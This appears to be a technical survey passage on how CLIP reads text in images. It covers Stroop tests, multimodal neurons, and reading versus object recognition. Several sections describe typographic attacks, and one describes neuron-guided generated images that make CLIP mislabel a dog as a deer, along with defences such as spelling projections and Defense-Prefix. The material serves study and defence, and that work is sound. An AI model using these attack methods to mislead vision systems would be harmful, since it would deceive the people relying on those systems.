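In the Stroop test, people have to name the ink colour of a printed colour word. They are slower and make more mistakes when the two conflict, as when the word "red" is printed in blue. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP such images and had it choose among captions of the form "my favorite word, written in the color ___". Unlike people, CLIP can't take longer on a harder image, but they report that it had a very high error rate.

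In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale. With words on a white background, CLIP chose the written colour for 81.1% of the images and the font colour for 16.7%. They then made 495,000 images with coloured backgrounds, for which CLIP chose the written colour 59.5% of the time, the background colour 38.0% and the font colour 2.4%.

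The results varied with the caption. On the coloured backgrounds, the caption from Goh and colleagues' test gave 61.0% for the written colour, while "The text says ___" gave 85.2%. No caption gave more than 2.4% for the font's colour. However, CLIP only matches a caption with the picture and doesn't treat it as an instruction to ignore the word.

Part of the failure may have nothing to do with reading. When Arias and colleagues showed CLIP a plain coloured shape on a background of another colour, with no text, it chose the background's colour for 78.6% of images and the shape's for 20.4%. Thin letters cover even less of the picture than most shapes, so their colour is a weak cue. Meaningless strings in coloured letters would have been a useful control. CLIP's tendency to choose the written word over the background's colour is better evidence that it prefers reading, because the background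 covers most of the picture.

### Why a single neuron is a poor unit

The neuron behind the "trash" attack responds to waste containers, but also to necklaces. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several things with no obvious connection. If it fires, you can't tell which of them is in the picture.

Some of these odd combinations may come from rendered text. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group are spelled similarly. Goh and colleagues suggest that such concepts may overlap superficially in one facet, such as text, and then extend to different kinds of photographs, but they haven't ruled out coincidence. If they are right, a neuron can respond to a thing and to a written word because the word looks like the thing's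 name, even though it means something else.

CLIP also recognises many things that have no neuron of their own. It represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons. OpenAI reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but its researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a simple combination of neurons for "California" and "city" that would explain this.

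### Following a neuron's effect to the embedding

A neuron's activation shows which inputs activate it, but not how it affects the model's answer. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured that effect in vision transformers, mainly OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The neurons they studied are in the MLP blocks, so they are a different kind of unit from the filters of RN50x4.

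An MLP neuron computes an activation for every token and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the token's residual stream. Its addition to the class token contributes directly to the embedding, but this contribution hardly changes from one image to the next. Ablating the neuron and measuring the total change doesn't reveal much either, because other neurons carry the same information and later layers compensate for the loss.

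Gandelsman and colleagues therefore followed one set of paths, from the neuron to the attention heads in later layers, from those heads to the class token, and from there to the embedding. They call the sum over these paths the second-order effect. For a given neuron and an image *I*, it is

$$\text{effect}(I) = \sum_{h} c_h(I)\, v_h, \qquad c_h(I) = \sum_{i} a_{h,i}(I)\, p_i(I), \qquad v_h = P\, W_h\, w$$

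Here *h* runs over all the heads in later layers and *i* over the tokens. The number *c* depends on the image: *p* is the neuron's activation at a token, and *a* is the weight with which a head copies from that token to the class token. The vector *v* is the same for every image: *w* is the neuron's fixed vector, *W* is the matrix by which the head transforms what it copies, and *P* is the final projection into the embedding space. So each head supplies a fixed arrow in the embedding space, and the image determines how long each arrow is. (The formula leaves out the model's normalisation steps, which the experiments include.)

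To measure how much these effects matter, they replaced each neuron's effect with its average over about 5,000 ImageNet images, one whole layer at a time. Layers 8 to 10 of the 12 mattered most. Averaging the second-order effects of layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. When they instead averaged the neurons' activations and let the later layers respond, accuracy was still 52.3%, which illustrates how well the model compensates.

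Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of the images. Averaging out its effect on the other images made little difference to accuracy, but averaging it out on only the 100 images where it was largest caused a significant drop.

Although the attention heads contribute different vectors, Gandelsman and colleagues found that they could approximate each neuron's effect as a single direction *r*, multiplied by a number that depends on the image, plus a constant. Replacing the true effects with this approximation hardly changed accuracy. In layer 9, the direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variance, but the remaining variance rarely affected ImageNet labels.

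Gandelsman and colleagues compared directions in the embedding space with captions using an algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit. It builds up the direction *r* from a small number of caption embeddings, adding at each step the one that best accounts for what is still missing. They chose the captions either from the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words or from about 28,000 image descriptions written by a language model. With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave almost the original accuracy. A list of 128 texts is too long to serve as a description of a neuron, so the paper shows only the first few for each.

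The top four words for neuron 2914 in layer 9 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has the largest effects include cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues count it as polysemantic. One could also say it has a single theme, expensive vehicles, since there is no sharp line between a broad theme and several meanings.

They did show that these overlaps can mislead the model. To get CLIP to take a dog for a deer, for example, they found words that shared neurons with "deer", had a language model write scenes combining a dog with those words, and generated 100 pictures from the scenes. On average, CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for 22.7 of them, compared with 0.3 when they used random neurons and 3.3 when they used words whose embeddings simply pointed towards "deer". Four other pairs of classes gave between 5.3 and 8.0 successes. These rates are low next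 to those of the typographic attacks, but the pictures mostly relied on objects. (The instructions for writing scenes did allow a sign with a place name, so a few pictures may have contained text.)

The method describes the direction in which a neuron pushes the embedding, not what activates the neuron. A neuron that pushes it towards the caption "yacht" might respond to boats, to the letters "yacht" or to both. Gandelsman and colleagues measured the effects on ImageNet photographs and didn't separate out responses to rendered text. They also held the attention weights fixed, so they left out any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend.

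### Does one neuron for both mean one concept for both?

Several arrangements would make a neuron fire for both Spider-Man and his name, so the Spider-Man neuron doesn't establish that CLIP has a single concept of Spider-Man and can't distinguish the character from his name. The breadth of the evidence gives the single-concept interpretation some support, because chance overlap is unlikely to produce a neuron that responds to photographs, drawings, slogans and associates of one person, and more strongly the closer the connection.

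The neuron may add up the outputs of separate detectors. Suppose one detector in an earlier layer responds to the shape of a spider, another responds to the letters "spider", and the neuron gives both the same positive weight. It will then fire for either. You can't tell from its activation alone which detector was responsible, but you can tell from the detectors themselves, and other neurons in its layer may also distinguish the shape from the word. RN50x4 still has letter detectors in its last convolutional layer, alongside the multimodal neurons.

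Arias and colleagues found this kind of mixture for colours. They sorted CLIP's neurons by which test images activated each one most strongly. Some neurons responded to a colour wherever it appeared, some to one colour's written name in any ink, and some to any word at all. A smaller number responded to both a colour and its name. The researchers were surprised to find some of these combined neurons in early layers. Neurons there take in only a small part of the picture, so some may respond to a few letters rather than the whole word.

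A single neuron's output can reach the embedding by different routes. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studied RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4, in which the output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer passes through several attention heads at once. Approximating each neuron's contribution by one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron gave 70.0%. Using one direction for each combination of a neuron and a head kept the full 70.7%. Through one head, for instance, a butterfly neuron had its largest effect on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it.

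Each head also has its own weights for different parts of the picture. If a neuron fires at both a note and an object, one head might give more weight to the note and another to the object, so the two responses would push the embedding in different directions. Bu and Gandelsman didn't test this with written words. Their combinations of neurons and heads still responded to unrelated things, so dividing neurons more finely doesn't guarantee units with a single meaning.

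How researchers choose examples also matters. Every neuron has some word that activates it most, and RN50x4 has about 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer, so a search for striking matches between words and pictures will find some by chance. Counting the neurons that meet a fixed rule is more convincing. Goh and colleagues looked at the five words that activated each neuron most and found 64 neurons for which all five were geographical. Many such neurons also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map, which would be hard to explain as luck.

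The layer that Goh and colleagues studied is almost at the end of the encoder. Given CLIP's training loss, we would expect to find neurons there that respond to both an object and its name, even if earlier layers process letters and objects separately. Because a multimodal neuron outputs only one number at each position, testing whether CLIP can still distinguish a word from an object requires looking at the activations of many neurons together.

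## Recognising letters and knowing what the word means

A neuron that fires for both spiders and the written word "spider" suggests that CLIP links the word with the animal. But a typographic attack can work without that kind of link. The text encoder receives the caption "iPod" as a string of letters, so the two encoders could match a photo of a note reading "iPod" with that caption by spelling alone, without linking the word to the device.

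### Three abilities and what a test must hold fixed

The simplest ability is detecting script, which means telling that a picture contains writing, whatever it says. Any patch pasted over an object might change CLIP's answer, so a test of this ability has to compare writing with other marks of the same size, colour and position.

Identifying letters means telling one string from another. A test of this should use pictures that all contain writing in the same style, with meaningless strings so that knowledge of words can't help.

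Linking a word to what it names is a further step beyond recognising its letters, and a test of it has to rule out matching by spelling alone. The right answer should share no more letters with the word than the wrong answers do, and photographs used as answers shouldn't have the name written in them.

Psychologists use similar distinctions. According to *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025), they ask people to name a written word, sort it by meaning, or decide whether it is a real word or a pseudoword, a meaningless string that follows the language's spelling patterns.

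### Matching photographs with pictures of words

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* tested the link between written words and the things they name without using the text encoder. The researchers embedded a picture of each class name with the image encoder of a ViT-B/32. They then labelled each photograph with the class whose word picture was closest to it. The photographs came from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories.

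| What the photograph is matched with | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the class names | 15.58% | 10.58% |
| Plain captions, through the text encoder | 37.25% | 56.72% |
| Guessing | 0.27% | 0.1% |

Matching with word pictures is much less accurate than matching with captions, but it is 57 times as accurate as guessing on Places365 and 106 times as accurate on ImageNet. Guessing would be right 0.27% of the time on Places365 (one in 365) and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet (one in 1,000), though the paper swaps these two rates, apparently by mistake. Some of this success may come from matching spelling, because a photograph of a bakery can have "bakery" written over the door.

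Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, ran a more controlled version. They rendered each word on 96 text-free photographs in various fonts, sizes and colours. For every picture they also made a control, in which a scrambled texture of similar contrast replaced the letters. Write *f*(*s*, *w*) for the encoder's output when word *w* appears on background *s*, and *w̃* for the scrambled version. The encoder's average response to the word is

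$$d_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(s,w) - f(s,\tilde{w})\big]$$

Subtracting the control removes most of the response to having something pasted on the picture. Gjølbye and colleagues then subtracted the average of *d* over all the words, which removes the response common to all writing and leaves the part that depends on the particular word. For objects, they similarly averaged over about 50 photographs of each ImageNet class and subtracted the average over all 1,000 classes.

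One test of 200 class names on a base-size CLIP encoder used the class token's final state before the last linear transformation. The right class was among the ten closest of the 1,000 for 85.5% of the names, compared with 1% by chance, and was the closest for at least half of the names.

This is far better than 10.58%, for several reasons. Gjølbye and colleagues chose single-word names that clearly fit one class, and preferred classes with little text in their photographs. Averaging removes much of what is specific to a single photograph. Subtracting the averages probably helps too, because some word pictures may lie closer than others to photographs in general, and a raw comparison would match them to many unrelated photographs. So the low raw score doesn't mean that the link between words and things is missing.

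### Random letters

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* also compared how well CLIP reads random strings and real words. The researchers rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters as images, with the same text as captions. They then had CLIP match each image to its caption and each caption to its image.

| Strings to choose from | Picture to caption | Caption to picture |
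|---|---|---|
| 20,000 real words | 76.38% | 91.46% |
| 20,000 nonsense strings | 61.77% | 79.19% |
| All 40,000 | 60.66% | 75.97% |

Guessing would be right once in 20,000 times. An encoder that only recognised familiar words as wholes would do little better on random strings. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, so CLIP can have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training. It must recognise a string from smaller parts, which could be single letters or short groups of letters.

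CLIP does 12 to 15 percentage points better on real words than on nonsense strings, so knowledge of words may help it to read them. But familiar sequences such as "tion" could help without any knowledge of what a word means. The text encoder, which was trained on captions containing the real words, may also explain part of the gap. The nonsense strings may also simply be harder to tell apart. If all lengths were equally common, a typical three-letter string would differ by only one letter from about 14 other strings in the set. Pseudowords with the same lengths as the real words would have been a better comparison.

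Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that the abilities also develop at different times. The models' understanding of what a picture shows improved gradually from early in training, while their ability to read text in it appeared abruptly and much later. Their ability to match images with rendered text developed even more slowly. The order may depend on the training data, because a model that Lin and colleagues trained on unfiltered image-text pairs from the web seems to have learned to read first.

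### Petrol, patrol and gasoline

Pictures of words can also be compared with each other. An encoder that registers only letters should place "petrol" close to "patrol", while one that also registers meaning should place it close to "gasoline". Gjølbye and colleagues checked, for 1,561 words, names and pseudowords, how often a word's partner was among its ten nearest neighbours.

| Encoder | One letter different | Synonym | Country's capital |
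|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 85.3% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Untrained vision transformer | 33.3% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Web-DINO-1B, no captions | 54.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-H, no captions | 60.7% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, a text encoder | 24.0% | 74.0% | 96.7% |

CLIP's image encoder captures some of a written word's meaning, but spelling matters more. The nearest neighbour of "petrol" is "patrol", and those of "porsche" are "porch", "perch" and "epoch". The nearest neighbours of "berlin", however, are "germany", "austria" and "poland", in that order. In 150 direct comparisons, a synonym was closer to the original word than a word differing by one letter only 13 times. Capitals may be close to their countries partly because the names appear together, on maps for instance, rather than because the encoder represents what either word names.

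Even an untrained network finds a third of the words with one letter changed, because the pictures share most of their pixels. The fair measure of what training adds is therefore the difference from the untrained network's result. CLIP's grouping of nouns by category improves from the middle layers onwards, but its links between countries and capitals improve mainly at the final layer.

Web-DINO-1B belongs to a family of encoders from Fan and colleagues that preserved letter shapes well enough for a language model to read them. It shows no sign of linking words by meaning, so an encoder can have the first ability without the second. DINOv3-H also learned from images alone, but it links words with each other and with the objects they name. Gjølbye and colleagues can't say whether it learned these links from the things around the words or from other text in the same images. Captions therefore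 aren't the only possible source of these links, which gives some support to the idea that CLIP learns from labels on things as well as from copied captions.

### Picture-word interference

Psychologists have another way to test whether a written word and an object share a meaning. In the picture-word interference task, people see a picture with a word printed on it and name the picture's category. A mismatched word slows them down, more so when it belongs to a similar category. The usual explanation is that the word "dog" and a picture of a dog activate the same representation of meaning. On this account, a related word activates a stronger competitor to the correct answer, though psychologists disagree about the stage at which this causes the delay.

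In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP a version of this task. They printed each of 150 words in red across the middle of each of 274 pictures, making 41,100 combinations. Twelve of the words were broad categories such as "animal", and 138 were specific ones such as "dog". CLIP, again a ViT-B/32, chose from either the broad or the specific labels. Because CLIP has no reaction time, they counted how often adding the word changed CLIP's label for the picture.

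| Labels to choose from | Word on the picture | Label changed | New label fits the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.77% | 99.28% |
| Specific | Specific | 73.97% | 93.49% |
| Specific | Broad | 41.24% | 45.70% |
| Broad | Specific | 28.29% | 36.30% |

The last column gives a share of the changed labels. In the top two rows, the written word is on the list, so CLIP can find it by spelling. In the bottom two rows, the word isn't on the list, but many of the new labels still fit it, as when "dog" written on a picture produces the answer "animal". This takes some knowledge of what words mean, which the text encoder could supply. If the captions for "dog" and "animal" have similar embeddings, the image encoder only has to match the letters "dog" to the "dog" caption, and the picture's embedding will also be near the "animal" caption.

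Writing can also change a label without conveying any meaning. In a further test, the word "animal" changed the labels of 57.66% of the pictures. The pseudowords "atipol" and "alipil" changed 26.64% and 28.46%, and the random string "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18.25%. These rates are close to the 28.29% in the table's last row, so much of the switching there may come from having letters across the picture at all. (The comparison is rough, since the two tests may have used different lists of labels.)

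Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, ran the Stroop test with a similar control. CLIP named the ink colour for only 20% of colour words in conflicting ink, but for about 78% of nonwords such as "GRIV".

### Does it matter whether the word is related to the picture?

To look for the human pattern, Lemesle and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each written word was to the picture's original label, using Word2Vec, a model that gives words similar vectors when they occur in similar contexts. The words that changed CLIP's answer were no more related to the picture than the words that didn't. This held for all the label lists, for six image encoders and for captions that specifically referred to the picture or the word. Similar spelling made no difference either. They concluded that the image encoder has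 no representation of meaning common to written words and images.

That conclusion goes too far. Suppose *x* is the embedding of the plain picture, *a* is what the written word adds to it, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the caption embeddings for the object and the word. CLIP switches from the object to the word when

$$a \cdot (w_2 - w_1) > x \cdot (w_1 - w_2)$$

The right-hand side is the object's lead before anyone adds the word. On a picture of a dog, "wolf" has a smaller lead to overcome than "chair". But if CLIP links words with meanings, the written word "wolf" will also raise the score for "dog" a little, which makes the left-hand side smaller too. The two effects could cancel, so related words aren't necessarily more disruptive. In people, by contrast, competition between related meanings takes time, which the experiments measure.

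Lemesle and colleagues also compared the embeddings of 156 pictures with each other, before and after printing the same word on all of them. They expected "animal" to affect pictures of animals differently from the rest. It made all the pictures more alike but didn't single out the animals, and "person" had much the same effect. This comparison could easily miss a modest link. Take two pictures whose embeddings *x* and *y* have length one, and suppose that both have the dot product *k* with the word's contribution *a*. Then their dissimilarity becomes

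$$1 - \cos(x+a,\; y+a) = \frac{1 - x \cdot y}{1 + 2k + |a|^2}$$

If *a* also has length one, and *k* has the invented values of 0.55 for animals and 0.50 for everything else, dissimilarities shrink to 32.3% of their former size among animals and 33.3% among other things. That difference would be too small to notice in a coloured chart. Lemesle and colleagues also directly compared pictures with and without the word, which is a better test, and again saw no effect specific to animals. But they used only a few broad words, and could again have missed a small effect.

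The two 2022 papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* describes Lemesle and colleagues' result as consistent with its own, although its photograph test found a weak link between words and things. Such a link can give results 100 times better than guessing without detectably affecting how often a word changes the label.

Later work did find that the choice of word matters. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) added 579 one-word class names to ImageNet photographs that a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B had classified correctly. Attacks succeeded more often when the word's caption had a high cosine similarity with the photograph before the word was added. Choosing words this way, while using each only once, improved the success rate by 21% over choosing at random. The same word choices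 also worked on InstructBLIP, a chat model asked to pick between the object and the written word. Its accuracy fell to 39% with the similar words and 49% with random ones, although it had done about equally well on both sets without the writing.

This doesn't contradict Lemesle and colleagues, because a high cosine doesn't guarantee a related meaning. One successful pairing was a baseball with "ballplayer", but another was a pizza with "sidewinder", a kind of snake. The inequality above also predicts the result even if the model makes no link between the written word and the object. When the plain photograph has a high cosine with the word's caption, the object's caption leads by less, and spelling alone could be enough to overcome that lead.

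*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that chat models do worse when image and text conflict than when they agree, but this result compares right words with wrong ones. To isolate the effect of meaning, an experiment would need pairs of wrong words in which only one word is related to the object, but both words' captions have the same cosine similarity to the plain photograph.

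## Separate directions for written words and visible objects

CLIP's image encoder places a written word somewhat closer to the thing it names than to other things, so reading and object recognition are not fully independent. They could still use mostly different directions in the embedding space. If so, you could remove the word from the embedding of an apple with a note on it and keep the apple.

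### What it means to separate them

A linear map turns one list of numbers into another, where each entry in the new list is a weighted sum of the original entries. Object and word information are linearly separable in CLIP's embeddings if one linear map keeps the object and discards the word, and another does the opposite. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase usually means that a flat boundary can divide two groups of points.) A projection is a linear map that keeps the part of an embedding that lies along certain directions and drops the rest. The directions that carry information about text in an image form a reading subspace.

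The directions for a written word and a visible object can be partly separate. If they meet at an angle θ, removing the word's direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the object's signal, which is all of it at 90 degrees and half of it at 30 degrees. The word "apple" and a picture of an apple have somewhat similar directions in CLIP, so removing one direction probably weakens the other signal a little.

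An encoder can give a written word and the object it names different directions even when the two are statistically dependent. For example, pictures containing the word "iPod" often show an iPod, but the encoder can still represent the word and the device separately.

Even if the two kinds of information are separable, the model may not use them separately, or at all. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *k*, and a third holds the full sum, but the output depends only on the third. Probes on the first two units would recover *i* + *j* and *k* perfectly, yet ablating both units would not change the answer. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this as a main limitation of probes. The limitation applies to the probes that Hufe and colleagues trained, which could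 identify the added class name from the final class token with over 99% accuracy in every model they tested.

### An apple on four axes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an embedding has only four entries, which measure how much a picture looks like an apple, looks like an iPod, reads "apple" and reads "iPod", in that order. A plain photograph of an apple is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a picture of the word "apple" is (0, 0, 1, 0). Training has pulled both towards the caption "apple", so that caption lies halfway between them:

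$$w_{\text{apple}} = \frac{(1,0,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_{\text{iPod}} = \frac{(0,1,0,1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Now someone puts a note reading "iPod" on the apple, and the picture's embedding becomes *x* = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). The cosines are

$$x \cdot w_{\text{apple}} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.42, \qquad x \cdot w_{\text{iPod}} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.57$$

CLIP answers "iPod". If you delete the two reading entries from the picture and both captions, and rescale each remaining vector to length one, the picture and "apple" both become (1, 0), and "iPod" becomes (0, 1). The picture's cosine is now 1 with "apple" and 0 with "iPod".

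The picture's embedding recorded the apple and the note separately. The mistake came from comparing that embedding with captions, because a single caption vector has to match both an object and its written name. A high cosine with "iPod" can result from either an iPod or the written word in the picture. A typographic attack can therefore succeed even if the image encoder keeps words and objects perfectly separate.

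### Why neurons can respond to both

Call the four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and suppose that the encoder's neurons measure these combinations instead:

$$n_1 = \frac{a+c}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad n_2 = \frac{a-c}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad n_3 = \frac{b+d}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad n_4 = \frac{b-d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Neuron *n*₁ fires equally for an apple and for the word "apple", much like the multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues found. No neuron here responds only to objects or only to words. But you can still calculate how much the picture looks like an apple from *n*₁ and *n*₂, because (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/√2 = *a*. For the apple with the note, both neurons are at 0.42, which gives the original 0.6.

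The new neurons' values are the coordinates of the same arrows on rotated axes. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so every cosine stays the same, and so does CLIP's answer. Written words and visible objects can therefore be completely linearly separable even when neurons respond to both a thing and its name. In this example, *n*₁ equals the dot product with the caption "apple".

### Learning to spell and forgetting to spell

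*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* looked for separate directions in the finished embeddings of a ViT-B/32, which have 512 entries. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and learned a matrix *W* that turns each embedding into a shorter list. Each training example had five parts:

- a photograph from ImageNet,
- a caption giving its class, such as "an image of a dog",
- a picture of a random string on a white background,
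- the same string as a caption, and
- the photograph with the string added to it.

Half of the examples used English words and the other half used random letters, so *W* couldn't rely on familiar words alone.

The researchers defined six losses, each of which rewards matching one kind of pair, as in CLIP's own training. Three of the pairs match because of text: the picture of the string with its caption, the altered photograph with that caption, and the altered photograph with the picture of the string. The other three match because of visible content: the original photograph with its class caption, the altered photograph with the class caption, and the altered photograph with the original. Write *L*(text) and *L*(object) for the sums of these two groups of losses. The "learn to spell" projection then minimises

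$$L_{\text{spell}} = L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{object}} + \gamma \lVert I - WW^{T} \rVert$$

and the "forget to spell" projection minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{object}} - L_{\text{text}} + \gamma \lVert I - WW^{T} \rVert$$

The last term is a penalty that is zero when the rows of *W* are perpendicular and have length one. *W* then measures how far an embedding extends along each row's direction, without stretching any of them. The researchers used only four of the six losses for each final projection, because they preferred the results with that selection.

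They tried 32 to 512 directions for spelling, in steps of 32, and 64 worked best for reading nonsense strings. With all 512, *W* is just a rotation and makes almost no difference. For forgetting spelling, 256 directions worked best.

The reading subspace and the object subspace may overlap, because the researchers trained the two projections separately and the penalty keeps directions perpendicular only within each projection. These numbers therefore don't mean that CLIP has 64 directions for reading and another 256 for objects.

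The table gives percentage accuracy on validation data. In the first two rows, CLIP chooses from 1,000 classes. In the others, it must find the correct match among about 20,000 candidates.

| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to class name | 56.72 | 0.19 | 50.37 |
| Photograph with added word to class name | 33.04 | 0.13 | 40.62 |
| Picture of a real word to that word | 76.27 | 91.89 | 1.39 |
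| Picture of a nonsense string to that string | 61.88 | 88.15 | 0.09 |
| Photograph with added word to that word | 62.57 | 90.30 | 0.18 |
| Photograph with added word to the original photograph | 89.97 | 1.21 | 97.84 |

With the "learn to spell" projection, CLIP reads better than before but can hardly recognise any objects. The "forget to spell" projection preserves most of its object recognition, but CLIP can no longer match pictures of words to captions. It would be hard to get both results if the embedding stored words and objects in the same directions.

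"Forget to spell" doesn't remove all information about the word, though. In a further test, it still matched a photograph with an added word to a plain picture of the same word in 9.14% of cases, far above chance but well below the 98.87% for the original embeddings.

The spelling projection also works on lettering unlike the computer text it was trained on. In a test with photographs cropped to single words, CLIP chose the right word from a list of 1,000 for 69.43% of them using its full embedding and 64.56% using only the 64 spelling directions.

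### Generating pictures from the projections

The researchers also used CLIP to guide an image generator toward a text prompt, repeatedly adjusting the picture to raise the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. With ordinary CLIP, the resulting picture often has the prompt spelled out in it. Applying a projection to both embeddings before taking the cosine shows what kind of picture scores highly under that projection.

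They generated 1,000 pictures from real words and 1,000 from nonsense strings for each version, then ran a text-recognition program on them. A picture counted as containing text if a detected word covered over 10% of it and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The share of pictures with text was about 25 percentage points higher with "learn to spell" than with ordinary CLIP, and about 55 points higher than with "forget to spell".

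The second projection reduced the share by about 30 percentage points from ordinary CLIP's level. It still produced some letters, and nonsense prompts led to textures resembling an unfamiliar script. Two shared letters is a lenient standard, but it applied to all three versions. Unlike most of the other tests, this one doesn't rely on photographs with words pasted over them.

### What forgetting costs

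"Forget to spell" raised object accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on the researchers' own 180 photographs of typographic attacks. On ImageNet photographs with added words, accuracy rose much less, from 33.04% to 40.62%, and on ordinary ImageNet photographs it fell from 56.72% to 50.37%. Adding a word still lowered the projected model's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the original model.

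The penalty on *W* was essential. Without it, "forget to spell" recognised only 12.89% of ordinary photographs and 9.40% of those with added words, and the generated pictures collapsed into a single pattern on a red background. This is probably because the loss subtracts some of its terms, so training can keep lowering the total by making words harder to match, even if this ruins the embedding for objects. Requiring *W* to keep its directions perpendicular and of equal length leaves fewer ways to do that.

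Azuma and Matsui later tested the published projection on ten collections of ordinary pictures. Average accuracy fell from 61.55% to 49.50%. The drop was especially large for a collection of car models, from 58.72% to 40.33%.

Most of this drop in accuracy must come from damage to object recognition. Some could come from the loss of useful reading, since a car may have its name on the back, but a 2024 test suggests that reading contributes little on these collections. *CLIP in Mirror*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, flipped the pictures left to right, which makes most writing illegible but leaves objects recognisable. CLIP's average accuracy on the same ten collections fell only from 61.59% to 61.38%, a much smaller drop than the projection caused.

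*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a general reason to expect such damage. A classifier trained to find one property can also rely on features that merely correlate with it, so removing what the classifier uses may remove more than the property. Most of the objects in the projection's training data came from ImageNet, which has few categories for car models, so the training may not have penalized losing the details that distinguish one car model from another.

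### Did the training impose the separation?

The researchers trained *W* with labels for the string and object in each picture. One could therefore object that this training created the separation and that it has little to do with how CLIP works.

However, a linear map can't add information to an embedding. If *x* is the picture's embedding and *w*ᵢ is a caption's, the cosine after projection is

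$$\cos(Wx, Ww_i) = \frac{x \cdot (W^{T}W w_i)}{|Wx|\,|Ww_i|}$$

The length |*Wx*| is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. You would get the same labels by leaving the picture's embedding alone and replacing each caption vector *w*ᵢ with *W*ᵀ*Ww*ᵢ/|*Ww*ᵢ|. Everything that "forget to spell" uses to recognise the apple was therefore already in the original embedding. The training supplied the choice of directions, which is why the losses on unfamiliar kinds of object matter.

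Whether CLIP uses the reading directions is a separate question that requires ablation to answer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) ablates a property instead of a component, and "forget to spell" is effectively a test of this kind. Removing the reading directions made CLIP much more likely to name the object in the 180 photographs, so those directions had influenced its answers. But this doesn't show that CLIP reads words and recognizes objects in separate steps. In the four-axis example, CLIP uses all four entries just by adding up their contributions to each cosine.

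Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, turned the choice between word and object into an adjustable setting. They trained a linear map on both encoders' outputs to prefer the true object over the written word. Any such map amounts to a set of perpendicular directions *v*ᵢ and a strength σᵢ for each. Raising every strength to the power *t* gives the score

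$$\sum_i \sigma_i^{2t}\,(v_i \cdot x)(v_i \cdot w)$$

Setting *t* to 0 gives CLIP's original score, and setting it to 1 gives the score from training. Afzali and colleagues varied *t* from −4 to 4 without further training. Higher values favoured the object and lower values the word, with little effect on overall accuracy. They conclude that the distinction is linearly separable.

The trade-off alone is weak evidence for separate directions. CLIP gives each picture only one label, so if it names the object more often, it will usually name the word less often, however the embedding stores them. Negative values provide stronger evidence. Training had rewarded only choosing the object, yet using negative values to reverse the adjustment made CLIP favour the word, so the map had found directions that distinguish the two.

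### Defense-Prefix: changing only the captions

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, learns only the vector for one made-up word, which the user puts before each class name. The caption "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a DP dog", where DP stands for the new word. The image embeddings and the text encoder's weights stay unchanged.

Training starts from pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with a wrong class name added. It minimises the sum of two losses:

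- The defence loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the true object in the altered picture, using captions with the prefix.
- The identity loss measures how much the prefix changes CLIP's probabilities for the ordinary picture. Azuma and Matsui gave it three times the weight of the defence loss.

The identity loss keeps "DP dog" close in meaning to "dog". Adding it raised average accuracy on the ten ordinary collections from 55.43% to 60.91%, slightly below plain CLIP's 61.55%. On three sets of photographed attacks, the prefix raised average object accuracy from 46.82% to 64.52%.

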